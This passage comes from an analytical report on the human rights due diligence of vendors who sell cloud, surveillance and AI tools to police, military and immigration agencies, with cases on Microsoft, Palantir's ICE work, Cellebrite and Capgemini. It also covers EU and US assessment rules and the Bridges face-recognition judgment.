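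Smith thanked the *Guardian* and said its reporting had drawn in part on outside sources with information Microsoft could not access. This fairly explains some of what Microsoft missed. But the shareholders' briefing makes a point that is hard to answer: the reporters also used Microsoft's internal documents, so at least part of the evidence was already inside the company during the first review. In May, Microsoft had mainly asked whether its technology had been used to target or harm people, which may be why nobody looked closely at a storage project. Yet it had also cleared the ministry of breaking its terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, as it explained in August.

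Microsoft could not find out what the military did with the recordings. Smith addressed surveillance but not the allegation about choosing targets. Microsoft could hardly have tested that allegation using billing records and emails.

Microsoft was right to act before it had complete proof. The alleged harm was severe, and the company could restore a subscription later if the evidence proved unreliable. It also limited its response, keeping the ministry as a customer and continuing its cybersecurity work for Israel. Human Rights Watch (2025), with Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups, welcomed the decision and urged the company to go further.

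The suspension probably didn't end the surveillance. Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper.

### The shareholder proposal

On 1 July 2025, after the first review and five weeks before the August reporting, 59 Microsoft shareholders filed a proposal. They asked for a public report on how well the company's human rights due diligence worked, including whether customers were misusing its AI and cloud services. Together they held just over $80 million in shares, a tiny fraction of the company.

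Their briefing, written after the suspension, argued that journalists had repeatedly found problems before Microsoft did. It also questioned the choice of Covington & Burling, which had long worked for Microsoft and where Smith had once been a partner. Those ties were an avoidable weakness, but they do not discredit the second review, which ended with Microsoft taking action against a customer. The briefing is less reliable when it describes the 2023 assessment of US law enforcement sales as another finding of no harm, because Foley Hoag had concluded that Microsoft was directly linked to any abuses the New York police system enabled.

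Shareholders rejected the proposal at the annual meeting in December 2025. The reporting channel for employees could be the most important of Microsoft's later reforms. If some engineers did know what Unit 8200 was storing, the company needed a way for them to tell someone who could act.

### Palantir's policy and its change of course

In its human rights policy, Palantir describes four ways of managing risk from customers: privacy features in the product, vetting before work begins, review of new uses, and a response to claims of misuse. In response to such claims, the company says it will "explore using every means at our disposal", including contract provisions, help for investigators and ending the relationship. Palantir does not monitor everything customers do, citing legal, ethical and privacy reasons, and does not extend the policy's commitments to them.

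A company that does little monitoring after a sale must rely heavily on its initial vetting. In 2020 Palantir told Amnesty that it had declined contracts with Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, and with Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), the branch of ICE that carries out deportations. It said it shared Amnesty's concern about serious abuses against migrants and the risk of disproportionate enforcement. At the time it worked only with ICE's investigations branch, which investigates crimes such as drug trafficking and human smuggling.

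That changed in April 2025, when Palantir agreed to build a prototype of ImmigrationOS. Amnesty International's *Palantir* (2025) reproduces the correspondence that followed. Amnesty wrote on 10 July that the earlier refusal proved Palantir could recognise the danger. Palantir replied two weeks later, confirming that the new work "directly serves ERO's mission" and saying that it supports agencies and institutions rather than particular administrations. This is difficult to reconcile with its 2020 statement, which expressly declined the work "under the current Administration".

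Amnesty had written that ImmigrationOS could monitor social media and that its functions matched those of "Catch and Revoke", a State Department effort to cancel the visas of foreign students and others. In its reply, Palantir denied any part in that effort. Amnesty then withdrew the claim about ImmigrationOS's monitoring abilities, but maintained that ICE carries out the resulting arrests and that Palantir supplies ICE.

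On 8 August, in the last message of the published correspondence, Amnesty sent Palantir eight further questions. It asked what risk assessments Palantir had made before signing or renewing ICE contracts, how it kept its technology from being used against student activists, when it would end a government contract, and whether any of its employees worked inside the agencies.

### Two accounts of Elite

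In early 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, asked Palantir how it applied its policy to ICE. Palantir (2026) replied on 6 March with its fullest public description of Elite, which it called a tool for finding the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. The company said its own role was to connect data that ICE was already entitled to use. It denied that Elite's purpose was to find places where many people might be detained.

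An ICE officer identified as J.B. had given a different account under oath in Oregon. He said the app "tells you how many people are living in this area" and how likely they are to be there, according to testimony quoted by The Daily Beast. He added that it could show 100 percent and be wrong. Judge Kasubhai found in his 27 February opinion that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farm workers lived, Biometric Update reported.

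EFF also cited a leaked user guide with instructions for operators to switch off filters and "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset". This may be the most important detail in the dispute, because the setting that shows everyone at once was built into the product. Had officers used a narrow tool for a wider purpose, Palantir could reasonably have called it misuse. The dataset might still be a short list of people with removal orders, in which case Palantir's description would be accurate. But the officers testified that the map included people with any "immigration nexus", even naturalised citizens, which suggests a much wider group.

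Palantir could clear up much of this by explaining what the filters do, who asked for the option to turn them off, and what a Special Operations dataset normally contains. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) found that the public still lacks basic information about Elite's data sources, accuracy and contract, and about the training officers receive.

### The questions Palantir left open

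EFF asked what due diligence Palantir did when it first contracted with ICE, how it had reviewed the work since, what reports of misuse it had received, and what it had changed in response. Palantir mainly described its general approach. It said that it assesses risk when it takes on customers, designs uses with them and makes product decisions, and that it regularly turns down work, but it gave no example from its work with ICE.

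Palantir's letter was more specific about what the company does not do. Palantir said that CBP is not a customer, and EFF accepted the correction. Palantir also denied building a master database of the population or a database of protesters. EFF replied that it had never alleged a single database. Its concern was a tool that lets an officer search many databases through one screen, which makes little difference to the person being looked up.

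Palantir relied on confidentiality for much of the rest. An agency may well have good reason to hide how it finds a violent suspect, but it is much harder to see why Palantir would need to keep secret how often it reviews its ICE work, who does the reviews, or whether a critical court opinion triggers one. Palantir's letter, sent a week after Kasubhai's opinion, did not mention the case.

The New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (4 February 2026) called on Palantir's independent directors to commission an outside study of its work for ICE and the Department of Homeland Security. A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice centre, notes that Palantir does not disclose whether it conducts human rights impact assessments.

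### Who reads the audit log

Palantir's main safeguard after the sale is what it calls an "indelible" audit log, which records every interaction with its platform. EFF accepted that logs can help but said they protect people only if someone uses them to detect harm and change the product, the access rules or the contract.

Events at ICE support that objection. Loftus (2026) reported in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that officers could use Elite before passing their background checks. One officer who joined during ICE's hiring surge said Elite was among the first apps new recruits receive, and five ICE officials said officers without completed checks were still working in their regions. A log would list these officers as authorised users, because ICE decides who gets an account. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior Homeland Security official, told Loftus that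 Elite had also not gone through the department's usual privacy protection process.

Palantir has described itself as a "data processor", meaning that it follows customers' instructions about what happens to their data. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *As Palantir’s Role in Government Grows* calls this an attempt, contrary to Palantir's own policy, to disavow responsibility for how customers use the product. The term comes from data protection law and is useful there, but it does not settle whether the design of Palantir's product made a wrongful arrest more likely.

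A vendor can learn a lot without reading personal files. Palantir could ask ICE for monthly totals of searches run with the filters off, users who lacked full clearance, and addresses that turned out to be wrong. ICE might object to the extra work, but it already has to produce more demanding reports in Oregon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Kasubhai ordered the government to report every 30 days on warrantless immigration arrests there and the facts behind each one.

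### Palantir's case for staying

Palantir argues that a contractor should not set government policy and that it is "not an oversight authority" over the executive branch. It thinks careful engineering does the most good in institutions whose work can threaten rights, and that leaving these institutions improves neither their work nor their respect for rights. It also says its support will not depend on a government's politics.

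Palantir offers one concrete example. According to its letter, the data it brings together includes whether a court has halted a person's removal and whether the person has a legal status that rules it out. Officers who see this before an arrest may leave alone people they would otherwise have detained. If Palantir could show that this happens often, it would have a real argument for staying.

Amnesty International agreed that Palantir should not make government policy but replied that the company still has to keep its products from contributing to abuse. If Palantir believes that staying leads to better outcomes, Amnesty wrote, it should show what it has done and what resulted. Palantir has published no figures on arrests avoided and no examples of ICE changing a practice at its request, though it may have done useful work in private.

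### Two companies that left

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells equipment that police use to unlock phones and copy their contents. In December 2024 Amnesty reported that Serbian authorities had used it on journalists' and activists' phones, and had put spyware on some of those phones. Cellebrite investigated and announced in February 2025 that it had stopped the relevant customers in Serbia from using its products. As with Microsoft, the decisive evidence came from outside the company, when Amnesty's researchers found traces on the victims' phones that a vendor would normally never see.

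The French IT group Capgemini announced in early 2026 that it would sell a small US unit with an ICE contract, after criticism from French lawmakers and others, according to a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis. Capgemini said it was selling because US rules on classified government work had prevented it from exercising proper control over the unit. A parent company cannot carry out due diligence on its subsidiary's work for an agency if it cannot find out what that work is.

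Such a sale ends the seller's involvement but does little for the people affected. The contract would normally go to the buyer with the rest of the business, and the buyer may care less about how ICE uses the service. If the contract's terms allowed, Capgemini could have reduced the harm more by letting it lapse before the sale. Cellebrite's decision affected the customer directly, though a suspension cannot recover data the police have already copied.

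### When leaving does more good than staying

Vendors usually give three reasons for not withdrawing: they would lose their influence over the agency, a less careful supplier would replace them, and a sudden exit could itself hurt people.

Keeping influence over an agency is worthwhile only if the vendor uses it. The vendor has the most influence before a renewal or an expansion, when the agency wants something from it. Feng and Stanley (2026) note in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign* that the ImmigrationOS contract runs until September 2027. Palantir could make any renewal conditional on changes such as blocking searches with the filters off. It could also refuse to add new functions before then, while continuing the services that ICE already uses.

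Money affects how willing a vendor is to take that risk. AFSC's *Purge Palantir Fact Sheet* (2026), from a Quaker organisation that campaigns against the company, puts Palantir's ICE contracts since 2011 at more than $287 million. That is about half of the $570 million Palantir earned from the US government in the last quarter of 2025. Palantir could afford to lose ICE as a customer, but it would probably worry more about its other federal work, including a purchasing agreement worth up to $1 billion that it signed with the Department of Homeland Security in February 2026.

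The argument that a less careful supplier will replace a vendor that withdraws is stronger for some products than for others. It has some force for cloud storage, as Unit 8200's reported plan to move to Amazon suggests. EFF had also written to Amazon and Google about their human rights commitments and received no substantive answer. But moving a huge archive takes time and money, and the next provider will know why the last one stopped. If every vendor stayed because another would step in, no agency would lose a supplier, however badly the agency behaved.

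The argument is much weaker for Palantir. ICE justified giving Palantir the ImmigrationOS work without competition by calling the company "the sole provider capable" of meeting the agency's needs. Agencies have an incentive to write this because it lets them avoid a tender, and Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues warn that agencies can use past dependence on a vendor to justify more dependence indefinitely. But if ICE's statement is even roughly accurate, a refusal by Palantir would have delayed the system considerably. Feng and Stanley treat this as one reason to hold the company more responsible. Another is that Palantir builds tools specifically for ICE, whereas a spreadsheet maker sells ICE the same product as everyone else.

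A vendor can cause harm by withdrawing suddenly. Palantir, for example, runs ICE's main case management system. If it shut the system down overnight, officers might no longer see that a judge had halted someone's removal, and lawyers could struggle to trace clients in detention. Nokia phased its withdrawal from an extreme-risk country partly to protect the people who used its networks.

This is a reason to withdraw services in stages, but it does not justify keeping all of them. Microsoft turned off the storage and AI services in question and kept providing cybersecurity support to Israel. Palantir could likewise disable Elite's map of potential targets first and keep the case records available until another system can take them over. On the public evidence, Palantir's case for continuing to supply the map is poor, because the harm is severe, a court has criticised the operations in which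 officers used it, and Palantir has not shown that its presence made the officers any more careful. The case for keeping the records available, at least for a while, is considerably better.

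## What the law requires of vendors and of the agencies that buy

Palantir is largely free, legally, to decide whether to keep supplying ICE's map of potential targets. No general US statute requires a company to check how its government customers treat people. The European Union has such a statute for very large companies, but it does not cover most of what government customers do. Agencies that buy AI have more legal duties than vendors, although legislators have written many exceptions for police and immigration work.

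### The EU's due diligence directive

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of June 2024 turned part of the UN Guiding Principles into law. It requires large companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their business, and to prevent, end or reduce it. The original version would eventually have covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million. The EU narrowed that scope in February 2026. According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, the directive now broadly applies to EU companies with 5,000 employees and a turnover of €1.5 billion, and to non-EU companies with a turnover of €1.5 billion inside the EU.

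Nokia, Ericsson and Capgemini are well above those thresholds, and Microsoft almost certainly exceeds the one for foreign companies. Palantir probably does not, because it earns most of its revenue in the United States. Cognitec, the subcontractor for the Home Office's age estimation software, is far too small to meet them. A size threshold limits paperwork, but a company's size is a poor indicator of whether its police technology is dangerous.

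Even for companies subject to it, the directive mostly does not cover what customers do with a product. Article 1 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), as amended, limits the duties to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries, and business partners in its "chains of activities". The 2024 definition of that chain includes suppliers, but on the customer side it includes only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, so it excludes a police force that uses the product. Nokia, for example, would have to examine a factory that makes its antennas, but not an interior ministry that uses its network to find protesters.

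A lawyer could argue that some of this harm still falls under the vendor's own operations, because a vendor that collects millions of photographs of faces without consent, or runs a face search on its own machines, does some of the intrusive work itself. The argument is fairly strong for collecting the photographs and much weaker for an arrest an officer later makes.

The directive could also help people whose data a vendor buys, because the seller of that data is a supplier. But according to the European Parliament's summary, a company that finds equally likely or equally severe risks in several areas may prioritise those involving direct partners. Location data is often resold several times before it reaches a police app, so the company that collected it may not be a direct partner of the vendor.

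Courts cannot test these arguments for some time. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass national laws, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029, according to the European Commission. The reporting rules start with financial years beginning in 2030. The 2026 changes also removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so victims would have to sue under national law.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the result a "massive rollback" but still a landmark for corporate accountability. Both descriptions are fair for supply chains. The cuts matter less for people harmed by police or immigration officers, because the 2024 version had already left out most of what a company's customers do.

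### Export controls and the State Department's guidance

Export law takes the customer into account, but only when technology crosses a border. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses, requires a licence to export listed items, including some interception and hacking tools. It also has a catch-all rule for unlisted products specially designed for covert surveillance of people's data and communications. An exporter needs a licence for such a product if a national authority tells it that the product may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that learns this from its own due diligence must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

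Due diligence can therefore stop an export, so it has more legal force here than almost anywhere else. But the rule also gives exporters a reason not to investigate closely, because their duty to report depends on what they know. The catch-all is also narrow, since it covers only covert surveillance. Cognitec would be exporting its software from Germany to Britain, which is outside the EU, but the catch-all probably does not apply because immigration officers will photograph people openly.

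The US Commerce Department has considered human rights in nearly all its export licensing decisions since October 2020. It can also put foreign companies on a trade blacklist, as it did with Hikvision, Dahua and NSO. In July 2024 it proposed new controls on face recognition systems and on exports to foreign police and security agencies, but it had not adopted them when the administration changed in January 2025. These export rules don't affect Palantir's sales to ICE, because both are in the United States.

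Many surveillance products need no export licence. The State Department addressed these in September 2020 with guidance for US companies that sell products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments. The department asks companies to examine how a customer could misuse the product, what the agency buying it has done in the past, and whether the country's laws and courts restrain surveillance. It lists warning signs for each question and suggests ways to reduce the risk, such as removing features, writing limits into the contract, setting up a complaints channel and withholding support after abuse.

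The US State Department's guidance was always voluntary, and its current status is unclear. The department's democracy and human rights bureau, which produced it, lost many of its staff and offices in the 2025 reorganisation. The guidance is still a good checklist for vendors because it covers the buying agency as well as the country. It deals only with foreign customers, but its questions about past abuse and independent courts are equally relevant to a sale to ICE.

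### The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU AI Act makes the organisation that uses an AI system (the "deployer") mainly responsible for assessing harm to rights, rather than the company that develops and sells it (the "provider"). *Article 27* requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they deploy most of the systems on the Act's high-risk list. The list includes many uses of biometrics, policing tools, and systems for migration, asylum and border control.

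Article 27 requires six elements, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in their current form. The examples in the table are for a hypothetical police force that wants to compare stills from security cameras with its custody photographs.

| What the assessment must describe | What the force might write | What it needs from the vendor |
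|---|---|---|
| How the agency will use the system | Detectives submit a still, and an analyst reviews the ten closest faces | The system's intended purpose |
| For how long and how often | About 40 searches a week for three years | Nothing |
| Who is likely to be affected | Suspects, bystanders, and people arrested years ago but never charged | Nothing |
| The specific risks to those people | A false match leads to an arrest, more often in some ethnic groups | Error rates by group and by image quality |
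| How people will oversee the system | Two trained analysts must agree before anyone acts on a match | Instructions on how to read the scores |
| What happens if the harm occurs | The force suspends searches, tells the person and investigates the complaint | Help in tracing the fault |

The force sends the results to a regulator on a template that the EU's AI Office has to develop, and must update the assessment when any of the elements changes. It can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case or rely on one the vendor has done. This is reasonable for two neighbouring forces with the same cameras and rules, but it could also let a vendor give every customer the same favourable document.

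Since July 2026 an agency has also been able to copy in or refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment, which saves work where the two assessments overlap. But an assessment of how a police force stores face images will not normally cover what happens to someone officers arrest by mistake.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not require the agency to consult the people affected, and it sets no level of risk at which the agency must drop the plan. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights also criticises the Act for having no clearly defined red lines, even after an assessment. A separate article bans some practices outright, but if a system is not banned, a police force could record a serious risk of wrongful arrest, describe its complaints procedure and go ahead.

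### What vendors have to hand over

Vendors must supply a high-risk system with instructions for use that cover its purpose, its accuracy, known risks to fundamental rights and how people should oversee it. "Where appropriate", the instructions must also cover how well the system works for particular groups. This seems appropriate for any face search, but the wording leaves a vendor some room to argue otherwise.

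Vendors must check that their systems meet the EU AI Act's technical requirements before selling them. For most policing and migration tools, they do this themselves. But an outside body must examine a biometric system if the vendor has not fully applied official technical standards, or if none exist. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum agency, that body is the public regulator. A tool that maps deportation targets would probably need only the vendor's own check to be sold in the EU, while a face search tool might need the regulator's.

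Many police products, including Elite, contain another company's AI. Under Article 25, the supplier of a model or component must agree in writing to give the maker of the high-risk system the information and technical access it needs. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added fines for breaking this duty. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

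A police force can also become the provider itself. If it buys a general-purpose chatbot and sets it up to rank suspects by how likely they are to reoffend, it has changed the product's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must then normally provide documents, information about known failures and access for testing. But the developer does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in a usage policy might be enough to do that.

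That exception is fair to a developer whose customer ignores its rules, but it could leave the least information about the riskiest improvised uses. A developer that knowingly licenses its model to a police software company still has to sign the written agreement.

### Exceptions for police, migration and border agencies

Public bodies normally register their use of high-risk AI in a public EU database, along with a summary of the rights assessment. Police, migration and border agencies register in a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national regulators can open, and their entries omit the summary. The regulator still receives the assessment results separately, but a journalist or a person facing deportation can see neither the entry nor the results. The UN Working Group notes that legislators added this secrecy during the negotiations.

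A vendor can avoid the high-risk rules for a system on the list if it concludes that the system is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. A vendor cannot do this for systems that profile people. It must still document its reasoning and register the system, but since July 2026 it no longer has to summarise its grounds in the database. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that this will make such systems harder to track. The change makes little difference for police and border tools because the public could not see those entries anyway.

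In an emergency, police can start using a high-risk system before a regulator has authorised it, as long as they apply for authorisation during the use or soon after. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. This rule suits emergencies such as kidnappings, where hours matter. It is less effective if officers have already used a result to arrest someone, because discarding the result does not release the person.

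Some safeguards apply specifically to policing. When officers use face recognition on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request permission beforehand or within 48 hours from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. They do not need permission for the first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects solely because of a match, but the word "solely" weakens this rule, since an officer nearly always looks at the match before making an arrest. They must also report their use to regulators every year.

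Agencies must also suspend use of a system that seems to present a serious risk, and tell the vendor. These reports could give a vendor some of the information that Palantir lacks or has not sought about ICE. But police do not have to pass on sensitive operational data, which the vendor may need to understand a wrongful arrest.

### When the assessment becomes compulsory

Agencies were due to start these assessments on 2 August 2026. The amending law came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It moved the date for systems on the high-risk list to 2 December 2027. The European Union said it delayed the date because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Without finished standards, it would be hard for a vendor to prove that it meets them.

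Once a vendor has lawfully sold one unit of a system before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that sells a face search system to one police force in November 2027 could sell it to twenty more in 2028, and those forces would apparently not need a rights assessment until August 2030.

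*AI Omnibus*, by the civil society law group ECNL, warns that vendors will probably rush systems to market before the deadline. The grace period makes this a reasonable concern, but AI companies update their products often, and a significant redesign would end the exemption early. The large EU databases used at borders have a separate deadline at the end of 2030.

The Act does not stop an agency from doing the assessment now. A vendor can also make the assessment a condition of sale, and would learn more about the planned use from the six answers than from most sales questionnaires.

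### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, offers a more thorough method called HUDERIA. Its AI committee adopted it in November 2024 to support the organisation's treaty on AI. The method is voluntary, and governments or companies can use it for any kind of AI system.

HUDERIA has four parts. Assessors first study the system, its setting and its likely risks, and decide whether a full assessment is worthwhile. They then identify the people who may be affected and work out how to involve them. Next, they rate each possible harm by how serious, reversible and likely it is, and how many people it would affect. Finally, they plan how to prevent or reduce the harm and provide remedies, and repeat the work as the system or its setting changes.

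The first three ratings closely match the Guiding Principles' test of severity. HUDERIA also covers effects on democracy and the rule of law, which matter when police scan a demonstration, because many people may stay at home next time even if each person suffers little harm. An agency could use HUDERIA to reach its conclusions and then enter them in the AI Act's template.

### The US assessment for high-impact AI

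Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to assess their "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Certain uses count as high-impact by default, including some kinds of biometric identification and law enforcement risk scoring, though an agency can explain in writing why a particular use does not. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

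Before deployment, the agency must write an impact assessment that covers:

- the purpose and the expected benefit;
- the quality of the data and the model's ability to do the job;
- the likely effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
- the costs, and the plan for reassessing the system later;
- the findings of a reviewer who did not help to develop the system;
- a formal acceptance of the remaining risk.

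The last two items are stronger than anything in Article 27 because they involve someone with less stake in the project and hold an official accountable for the decision. The agency must also test the system in advance, monitor it, train its operators, maintain human oversight and offer a way to appeal where appropriate. A companion memorandum on procurement directs agencies to write contracts that let them meet these requirements, so a vendor may have to allow testing of its product.

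Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements, and they are supposed to stop using any high-impact AI that does not meet them. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if it would seriously impede critical operations. Limited pilots are also exempt, which may explain why ICE moved its number-plate tool back to pilot status.

The memorandum is an instruction within the executive branch, so someone like M-J-M-A-, the woman arrested in Oregon, has no obvious way to enforce it in court. The White House can also replace it without Congress, as M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration.

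### Mobile Fortify in the Homeland Security inventory

In its January 2026 inventory, the Department of Homeland Security listed Mobile Fortify, a face-scanning app, as high-impact and already in use. ICE had started using it in May 2025, the month after the memorandum came out, and was still working on its impact assessment and its arrangements for monitoring the app. CBP, the border agency, also uses Mobile Fortify and reported that its own monitoring was sufficient.

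ICE had therefore deployed the app without an appeal process and without finishing the assessment that should come before deployment. In January, the department could answer that the deadline for full compliance was still three months away. That argument was reasonable for a system agencies had used for years, but weak for an app ICE adopted after the rules were published. From April on, the app would need a completed assessment, a waiver or another exemption.

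The department says Mobile Fortify is lawful and that no court has blocked it. It also says the app uses a deliberately high matching threshold and searches only a limited set of CBP's immigration records. A high threshold should reduce false matches, and limiting the records should reduce the number of people an officer can find. But in Oregon the app returned two different people for the same woman. One case is not enough to establish the error rate, which testing and monitoring should measure.

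### Does human review make a tool low-risk?

The department said it did not count Palantir's Elite as high-impact because officers review the leads and the AI only tidies addresses. M-25-21 largely rules out the first reason, because under it a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Otherwise an agency could exempt almost any system by having an officer approve its output.

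The argument about addresses is better. If a language model only copies an address from a warrant, the grounds for an arrest come from the warrant. Software that reads documents for a clerk is not dangerous just because the clerk works for ICE.

Whether this describes Elite depends on what the department counts as "the AI". If officers use Elite's map to choose which street to visit, the address is a principal basis for what they do next, even though an officer still has to find legal grounds for each arrest. A wrong address can send armed officers to a stranger's door before anyone reviews the warrant. The department's classification is therefore plausible for the text-extraction step but unconvincing for the product as officers use it.

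Palantir does not have to adopt the department's classification in its own due diligence. A vendor that knows how the whole product works can often see more easily than the agency that the extracted address determines who gets a visit.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

A British court had already considered whether human review can make up for an untested system. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, twice came within range of police cameras running live face recognition, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. South Wales Police used software from NEC, which now does the matching for Mobile Fortify. The system compared every passing face with a watchlist and deleted the images of people who did not match. Bridges sued the force with support from the rights group Liberty. He lost in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled largely in his favour in August 2020.

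The court found that the rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found fault with the force's data protection assessment. The force had wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy, so it had not properly assessed the risks to that right or the measures needed to deal with them.

The third failing concerned discrimination. British public bodies have a duty to consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes. South Wales Police had never tried to find out, directly or through independent testing, whether the software was biased. An expert witness explained that bias can arise when the photographs used to train a system do not represent everyone equally. The force could not examine the photographs used to train NEC's software because the company treated the details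 as commercially confidential. The judges thought NEC's position might be understandable, but held that it did not relieve the police of their duty to investigate.

The lower court was reassured that an officer checked each match before anyone approached the person. The Court of Appeal considered this irrelevant, because the duty was to investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. ICE officers face the same task, and can make the same mistakes, when Mobile Fortify shows them a "similar person".

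A force could comply with the judgment by writing clearer rules and testing the software for bias. The court did not find that the software was biased or ban live face recognition, and it accepted that the two deployments had been proportionate because the effect on Bridges was slight.

South Wales Police did not appeal, and it paused its live deployments. The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, published national guidance in 2022 on watchlists and where to use the cameras. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test NEC's software. In 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups or between men and women at a matching threshold of 0.6 or higher. At lower thresholds the software produced more false matches for Black people. South Wales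 Police then resumed regular live deployments.

The laboratory measured the software's errors without NEC having to publish its training photographs. These measurements are arguably more useful to the public than the photographs would be, because a balanced set of photographs does not guarantee equal error rates. The police could also act on the results, since an officer can set a threshold but cannot retrain the software. The results apply only to the version and settings tested, so each major update needs a new test.

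Under the judgment, a vendor's secrecy can make its product unlawful for a British police force to use. A vendor that wants to protect its training data can still sell, but it has to let someone independent measure the product's results.

### What the UN Working Group asks of states that buy AI

In its 2025 report, the UN Working Group asks governments to investigate AI systems before they sign contracts, without waiting for a lawsuit. It recommends that governments carry out human rights due diligence throughout a system's life, require the same of their suppliers, and use their purchasing power to raise standards. It also recommends that suppliers document what a system can do, where it fails and where its data came from. The recommendations are not binding, but they draw on the Guiding Principles, under which states are already expected to act as responsible buyers.

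The Working Group doubts that many agencies could do this today. Officials who buy AI often know much less about it than the seller and have little time to question the seller's claims. A few large companies develop most of the systems, so a government can become dependent on one supplier and lose its bargaining power. The group recommends training for buyers and praises standard contract terms, such as Chile's, which call for bias analyses and statistical measures of fairness from suppliers. Draft US contract terms, by contrast, would limit the policies that vendors can impose on government customers.

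The group wants specific limits and safeguards for AI in law enforcement, migration and border control. It also wants governments to publicly register the AI they use, including in high-risk areas. A public entry could name the product, its purpose, the legal basis and the assessment, as the Homeland Security inventory partly does, without revealing operational details such as whom the police are looking for.

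The group considers some uses incompatible with human rights, whatever the contract's terms. It lists live remote face recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring, and calls on states to agree on prohibitions. This goes further than the British court, which objected to how South Wales Police used live face recognition, not to the technology itself. The group does not explain in detail why no safeguards could be enough for a narrow use, such as a search for one missing child. Its case for prohibition is much stronger when cameras check every passer-by, all day, against a list of thousands. The group also criticises the AI Act for letting European companies export systems that the EU bans at home.

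Of the group's proposals, those on remedies would probably make the most difference to someone like M-J-M-A-. She would have a right to know that an agency had used AI in a decision affecting her, and a clear way to challenge it. The burden of proof would shift to the agency and the company, which would have to answer for the harm. At present, a person in detention would have to prove that an app she has never seen made a mistake, and to do that she would need records that belong to ICE and software that belongs to NEC.

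## Do assessments change deployment decisions?

South Wales Police had assessed its face recognition cameras before Ed Bridges sued, but commissioned bias tests only after it lost in court. An assessment like that can do harm by making an untested system look examined. There is only patchy evidence of how often vendors and agencies act on what their assessors tell them, partly because companies keep most of that evidence to themselves.

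### When an assessment deserves credit

After an assessment, a vendor can carry on unchanged, attach conditions, redesign the product, refuse the sale or stop supplying an existing customer. Refusal and exit do not always protect people best, although they attract the most attention. A police force that is refused a product can buy from a competitor, while a redesign that removes a dangerous function protects people for as long as the force uses the product.

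An assessment deserves credit for an outcome if the assessors recommended that outcome, or something close to it, before the company decided, and if no stronger cause, such as press exposure, staff protests, new laws or lost revenue, explains it.

Ruling out other causes takes judgement because they often overlap with the advice. It helps to check whether the decision followed the advice or some outside event, and what similar companies did without such advice. The test can still understate assessors' influence if their findings help employees or investors force a change later, and overstate it if a company orders a study of something it had already half decided to do.

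### Google's celebrity recognition tool

In 2019 Google was developing a tool to help film, television and sports companies find famous people in their footage. It hired BSR to assess the tool before launch. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) is a four-page summary that sets out the main recommendations alongside Google's responses, which few published assessments do. Google paid for the work and BSR kept editorial control. BSR worked closely with the product team but did not review data on the tool's performance.

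The assessors were concerned that "celebrity" has no agreed definition, so the database could include children or people who had never consented to be in it. They recommended a narrow definition, and Google said it would include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily attracting media attention. Google also accepted their proposal to let celebrities opt out.

BSR then asked Google to decide which customers could buy the tool. Google planned to approve only entertainment, media and sports companies that declared a permitted use and analysed professionally filmed material. Those rules would exclude a police force with security camera footage, which BSR had marked as riskier than mainstream film.

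The summary records no response from Google to one of BSR's recommendations. BSR pointed out that Google has "limited insight" into how customers use the tool, and proposed regular discussions with them about real uses and possible misuse, along with training.

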